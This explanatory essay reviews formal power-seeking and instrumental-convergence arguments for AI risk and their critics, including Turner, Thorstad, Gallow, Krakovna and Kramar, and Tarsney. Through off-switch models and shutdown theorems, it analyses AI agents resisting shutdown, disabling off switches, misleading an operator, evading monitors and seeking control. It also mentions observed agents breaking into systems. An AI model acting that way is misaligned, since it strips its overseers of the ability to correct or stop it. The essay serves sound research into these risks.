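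This is the best formal evidence that unrelated goals can produce conflict, but it depends heavily on how the experiment defines goals. On the small grid the agents can pass through each other, so neither can block the other's path. They conflict because each reward function assigns random values to the positions of both agents. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, the AI's movements would make no difference to the human. Making rewards depend on both positions is reasonable, because people do care what AI systems do to the world around them.

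The AI's POWER on the small grid was also almost the same wherever the human stood. The human did worse when the AI had many options, but the AI had almost nothing to gain from confining the human. This is closer to the worry that a capable AI with unrelated goals would be bad for people than to the worry that it would seek control over them. The human in this model also cannot adapt, bargain or reach for an off switch. Harris accepts that the model represents an already dominant AI and is less useful for the period before an AI becomes dominant.

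An AI can also harm bystanders without trying to control them. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) built grid worlds where an AI assistant shares space with several people. They found that an assistant trained to increase one person's information-theoretic empowerment can significantly reduce another person's influence, so control can be scarce even in simple settings. But the assistant was trained to increase control itself, whereas Turner's agents maximize ordinary reward functions.

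### Whether removing people closes off options

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that an agent inclined to keep its options open would want to get rid of people. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study an agent named Sia whose desires are random. Rationality still biases Sia towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or allow more choices later. Gallow finds no bias towards the other goals on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

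The bias towards predictability arises because an uncertain act's possible good and bad outcomes average out. A predictable act is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. Suppose one act leads to a single known outcome, and two others each lead to one of four equally likely outcomes. If Sia's desires for all nine outcomes are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the predictable act is best about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%.

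Gallow questions whether this gives Sia a reason to remove people, who are hard to predict. Any plan for doing so would depend at many stages on how people respond, and people under attack may be less predictable than people left in peace. A future without humanity might also contain fewer choices, because other agents who think and plan tend to force more decisions. In the comments on an earlier draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow says that two biases have opposite effects on whether Sia seeks power. There are more plans that seek power, because early power allows more choices later, but these plans leave more to chance. Gallow had "no idea" which bias would be stronger.

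*Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view, arguing that a superintelligent AI would prefer plans with a higher chance of success and would therefore want more direct control and fewer choices left to others. This argument is more persuasive for an AI with a definite goal that people might obstruct than for one whose desires are random. Gallow's point about choices also doesn't fit POWER exactly, because an opponent who forces Sia to choose between two bad outcomes gives it another decision to make but may put better outcomes out of reach.

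How people affect an agent's POWER depends on whether they close off more outcomes than they make possible. Suppose an agent can reach 10 lasting outcomes alone and another 10 only with people's cooperation. If it disables its off switch, people stop cooperating. If it leaves the switch alone, people shut it down with probability p and otherwise let it choose among all 20 outcomes. Under uniform IID reward and a discount rate of 1, disabling the switch gives the agent a POWER of 10/11. Leaving it alone gives p/2 + (1 − p) × 20/21, which is higher as long as p is below about 10%. If the agent can reach 100 outcomes alone and people add only 10, the threshold falls to about 0.2%.

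The agent may disable the switch even when doing so leaves it with less POWER. In the version with 10 outcomes of each kind, disabling the switch is optimal for more than half of reward functions once the risk of shutdown, p, exceeds about 1%. Yet when p is between 1% and 10%, the agent would have more POWER if it cooperated with people.

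## Do the theorems still support arguments for AI risk?

An argument for catastrophic risk needs more than the fact that power is useful. Thorstad divides the instrumental convergence thesis into three claims of increasing strength. The weakest, Goal Realization, is that certain things, such as power, would help agents with many different goals. Goal Pursuit adds that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

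Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence moves from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit in a single sentence, and Thorstad thinks that step needs an argument. How far an agent goes for power depends on what else it values. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want some money and influence, but few would do serious harm to get more, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

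Catastrophic Goal Pursuit therefore requires severe misalignment. An AI system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value some other goal so highly that achieving it outweighed the harm. Thorstad doubts that systems with a good grasp of morality will do either. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. The answer shows that the model can recognize such a wrong in conversation, but it is weaker evidence of how a model would behave during a long task, since an agent can know that an act is wrong and still do it.

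### What resistance to shutdown adds

Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting". He thinks their results best support the claim that an agent already pursuing goals that would disempower humanity is likely to resist shutdown. That would answer the objection that people could simply switch off a dangerous system, but it gives no reason to expect a system to be dangerous in the first place.

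Corollary 6.14 is broader than this reading suggests. It covers most reward functions, including ones that look harmless, so an agent with a modest aim might also resist shutdown and become hard for its designers to correct. But an agent can resist shutdown without disempowering humanity, for instance by misleading one operator. Thorstad accepts that the results would support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary for avoiding shutdown, but Turner and colleagues do not argue that agents would see it that way.

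### Reshuffled goals and actual agents

Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. In the paper's environment with two rooms and a shutdown state, he imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3, two states in the left-hand room at 2 each, two in the right-hand room at 1 each, and everything else at 0. This agent shuts itself down. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of one of the two states in the right-hand room, the agent goes right.

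There are 1,680 different ways to assign these values to the eight states. At a discount rate of 1, shutdown is the single best outcome in only 321 of them, or about 19%. Yet the agent Thorstad describes still shuts itself down, because it maximizes its own values, not the reshuffled ones. He calls the reshuffling "motivationally inert".

The count would matter if the agent could easily have had different values. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, considers this reading, on which the agent would have learned something like a reshuffled reward function if its design or environment had been slightly different. He replies that this assumes designers have very little ability to steer a system away from catastrophe, and that the assumption needs an argument.

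Thorstad's later paper draws a comparison with his own values, which put helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. With different parents, genes and upbringing he might have been a different person, but it does not follow that he could easily have had the two values reversed. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping her is best in only 6 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, but adding these options does not make him more likely to commit a crime.

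The comparison shows that a count of possible goals is not a probability, but it doesn't show that dangerous goals are improbable. Thorstad's values came from the kind of upbringing that usually produces people who don't rob old ladies, and the two sides disagree about whether AI training is as reliable. He expects a superintelligent agent with imperfect training to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. An opponent could agree but deny that the agent would act on that conclusion.

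Turner and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. In a footnote to their definition of "most", they accept that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. In their discussion section, they write that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking wherever the theorems apply. But they add that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. This leaves their argument that it "may be hard" to find reward functions that do not encourage bad power-seeking, though the theorems do not measure how hard it is.

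Turner's early defence was an analogy. Suppose you had good formal reasons to think that typing random strings would usually blow up your computer and kill you. You would want to know what causes the explosions before you typed your thesis, even though a thesis isn't random.

This is a good argument for caution when we know nothing else. But if thousands of people had already typed their theses unharmed, the proportion of deadly strings would hardly matter. We would learn more by asking how theses differ from random strings or, for AI, how training selects goals.

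### Turner's change of mind

In 2021 Turner still defended POWER as a very good proxy for ordinary power. By May 2023 he called his original post "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. He based this on the role of reward in training, not on the definition of POWER.

Turner had set out this view in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts its neural network so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The reward affects the size and direction of each adjustment, but the finished network need not represent the reward or try to increase it. Turner and Tadepalli say in a footnote to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that reward changes how a network generalizes but does not ensure that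 the network will keep optimizing reward in situations unlike its training.

The original theorems describe policies that are optimal for a reward function. If trained systems do not optimize the reward functions they are trained on, we can infer little about their behavior by counting those functions, however well POWER matches ordinary power. Turner added a warning to the original post that it was a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. He also said he wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner, though he thought the research was more useful than nothing.

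Turner did not concede the objection about meaning, but he moved closer to Thorstad on the counting, since both now think that predictions about AI systems depend on how training shapes them. Turner had also called it unrealistic to assume that every reshuffled version of a goal is one that people might specify.

He later widened his criticism, writing in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) that the alignment field is "partially founded on fundamentally confused ideas". He worried that lobbyists, activists and researchers in Washington were basing some of their policy proposals on unsound arguments.

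### Agents that need not be optimal

Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a utility function, is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some reshuffling turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. Then, within each orbit (a group of settings that reshuffling can turn into one another), at least as many settings favour B as favour A.

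In their simplified version of Pac-Man, the player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If the three utilities differ, two-thirds of the reshufflings favour survival, as in the wait game, because death can swap utilities with either fruit. More generally, if n different reshufflings each turn settings that favour A into settings that favour B, and no two ever produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings favour B as A. This result settles the question of whether more symmetries guarantee a stronger tendency, which the 2021 paper left open.

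The retargetability condition covers some very crude procedures, though not one that always chooses death. One procedure that qualifies reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Another ignores its settings and picks at random among three outcomes, only one of which is death, so it survives two times out of three. This random procedure satisfies the theorem although it has no goal and would have no reason to resist anyone. A "tendency to seek power" in this sense may mean nothing more than that most of the possible outcomes involve staying alive.

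Turner and Tadepalli's example for trained systems is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a series of rooms. An agent can get a key in the first room but must leave to get a sword. If it stays because the key earns more reward, swapping the two rewards should make it go for the sword, provided that the learning algorithm explores far enough to find one. An older algorithm, DQN, never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards can't redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will usually be more retargetable. Developers want systems that they can direct to many tasks, so they may be trying to create the retargetability behind the tendency.

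This work answers the complaint that real agents are not optimal. It also partly answers Turner's own objection, because reward can be just an input to training, and the trained agent need not try to maximize it. Turner thinks this work is more likely than the earlier paper to apply to realistic agents. But the theorem's conclusion is still a count of settings, so Thorstad's objection still applies. Applying the theorem to advanced AI also relies on what Turner and Tadepalli call speculation, that highly capable agents may optimize internal goals and that different rewards would produce different goals.

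### Counting only goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, respond to the problem of unlikely goals by counting only the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They call these the training-compatible goal set. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end were both compatible with training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

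Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in an unfamiliar state where it can either shut down or carry on. In their model, shutdown gives its reward only once, while the agent can return to some other states repeatedly. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, shutdown must have a higher reward than any state the agent could visit often enough. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of such a state makes carrying on optimal. Neither state appeared in training, so the swapped goal fits the training equally well.

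A state qualifies if the agent's discounted number of visits to it can exceed one. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so nine such states make it at least 90%. In a deterministic world with a discount rate of 0.9, any state within 22 steps qualifies if the agent can stay there.

The restriction excludes goals that conflict with the agent's training, without assuming that the agent learned the reward function its designers used. But Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, and that the agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Together, these assumptions mean that training teaches the agent nothing about the new situation. Under them, someone who had learned to help old ladies would be as likely to rob the first old man they met as to help him.

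CoinRun itself suggests that learned goals are less random than this, since the agent learned a wrong goal that was closely related to what its designers had rewarded. Turner objected that, with a random choice of goal, the results would not apply to trained networks such as large language models. The reply was that motivations tied to past rewards are also training-compatible goals, and that they would produce some power-seeking because gaining power often goes along with reward. This is a plausible claim about what training reinforces, but it does not depend on the count. The count also treats shutdown as a single state, an assumption that Thorstad exploits with Dreamland.

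*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues for AI risk from explicit claims about training. A misaligned system that expects its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour will behave well, and the reward it earns will reinforce the goals behind that behaviour. After deployment, the system will seek power more directly. The theorems could support only one premise of this argument, that many goals give a reason to seek power.

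### Power that cannot always be ranked

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney agrees with Thorstad and Gallow that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent goal, but he thinks the idea contains some truth. In his model, agents move through a decision tree of choices and chance events until they reach a final outcome. At each point, an agent has a set of available lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about. The agent has more power when that set is larger.

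Tarsney models ignorance about an agent's goals with a random utility function. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, leave every utility function possible, and give zero probability to complete indifference. He then compares four ways in which position A can offer more power than position B:

| Relation | A offers more power than B if | An agent with random goals is |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B does, and others too | more likely to choose A |
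| Interiority | B's lotteries all lie inside A's set, with room around them in every direction | almost certain to choose A |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling outcomes | at least as likely to choose A |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling outcomes | more likely to choose A |

For example, destroying an agent leaves a single lottery over outcomes, and a surviving agent could usually bring about the same lottery by doing nothing. Survival therefore offers at least as much power as destruction, and normally more.

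Gallow warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. One could make the same complaint about POWER. Tarsney admits that his results for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but replies that they also have implications for what agents will give up. If A offers more power than B by interiority, almost any agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome for a chance of reaching A.

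Few real choices fit these relations, because most actions rule out some options. POWER doesn't avoid this problem by giving every state a number, because Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict the choices of random agents under every distribution that meets his conditions.

His proof uses a choice like the following, with four possible outcomes. At A, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. At B, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It prefers A, because it can get an expected value of 1 there and only 5/6 at B. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It prefers B, because it can get an expected value of 1/2 there and only 1/3 at A.

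If we average over independent uniform utilities, as in the simplest version of POWER, A and B both score 0.6. A distribution with more agents of one kind would break the tie. So POWER can rank every pair of states only because someone has chosen a distribution of goals.

### Near-absolute power

Instrumental convergence is a better guide to an agent's behavior when the agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power could get whatever it likes best, so no other position would be better for it. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney expects most agents with a good chance of gaining it to be tempted, unless their other prospects are already very good or the attempt would require too much sacrifice. In a world where even the strongest agents cannot hope for such power, and where seeking power might mean giving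 up a quiet private life, convergence may predict little.

Under Tarsney's definition, one person's power need not come at another's expense. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that each would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. But when people want different things and will not defer, one person's ability to get an outcome depends on others being unable to prevent it. An AI that could bring about almost any outcome against people's wishes would also have power over them in the ordinary sense, so the formal and ordinary ideas of power differ least in the case that worries people most.

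Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and he is unsure how much weight the overall argument for risk deserves. He says that even a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad could agree with that and still ask why anyone should put the chance that high.

Observed misconduct by AI agents is evidence about the effects of training, which the theorems leave open. If an agent breaks into a computer system or evades a monitor, its training did not prevent this, even if the agent can explain why such conduct is wrong. But the agent may have wanted access only for one narrow task, not for wider control. To test for instrumental convergence, investigators would have to give similar agents very different goals and see whether they all behaved the same way.
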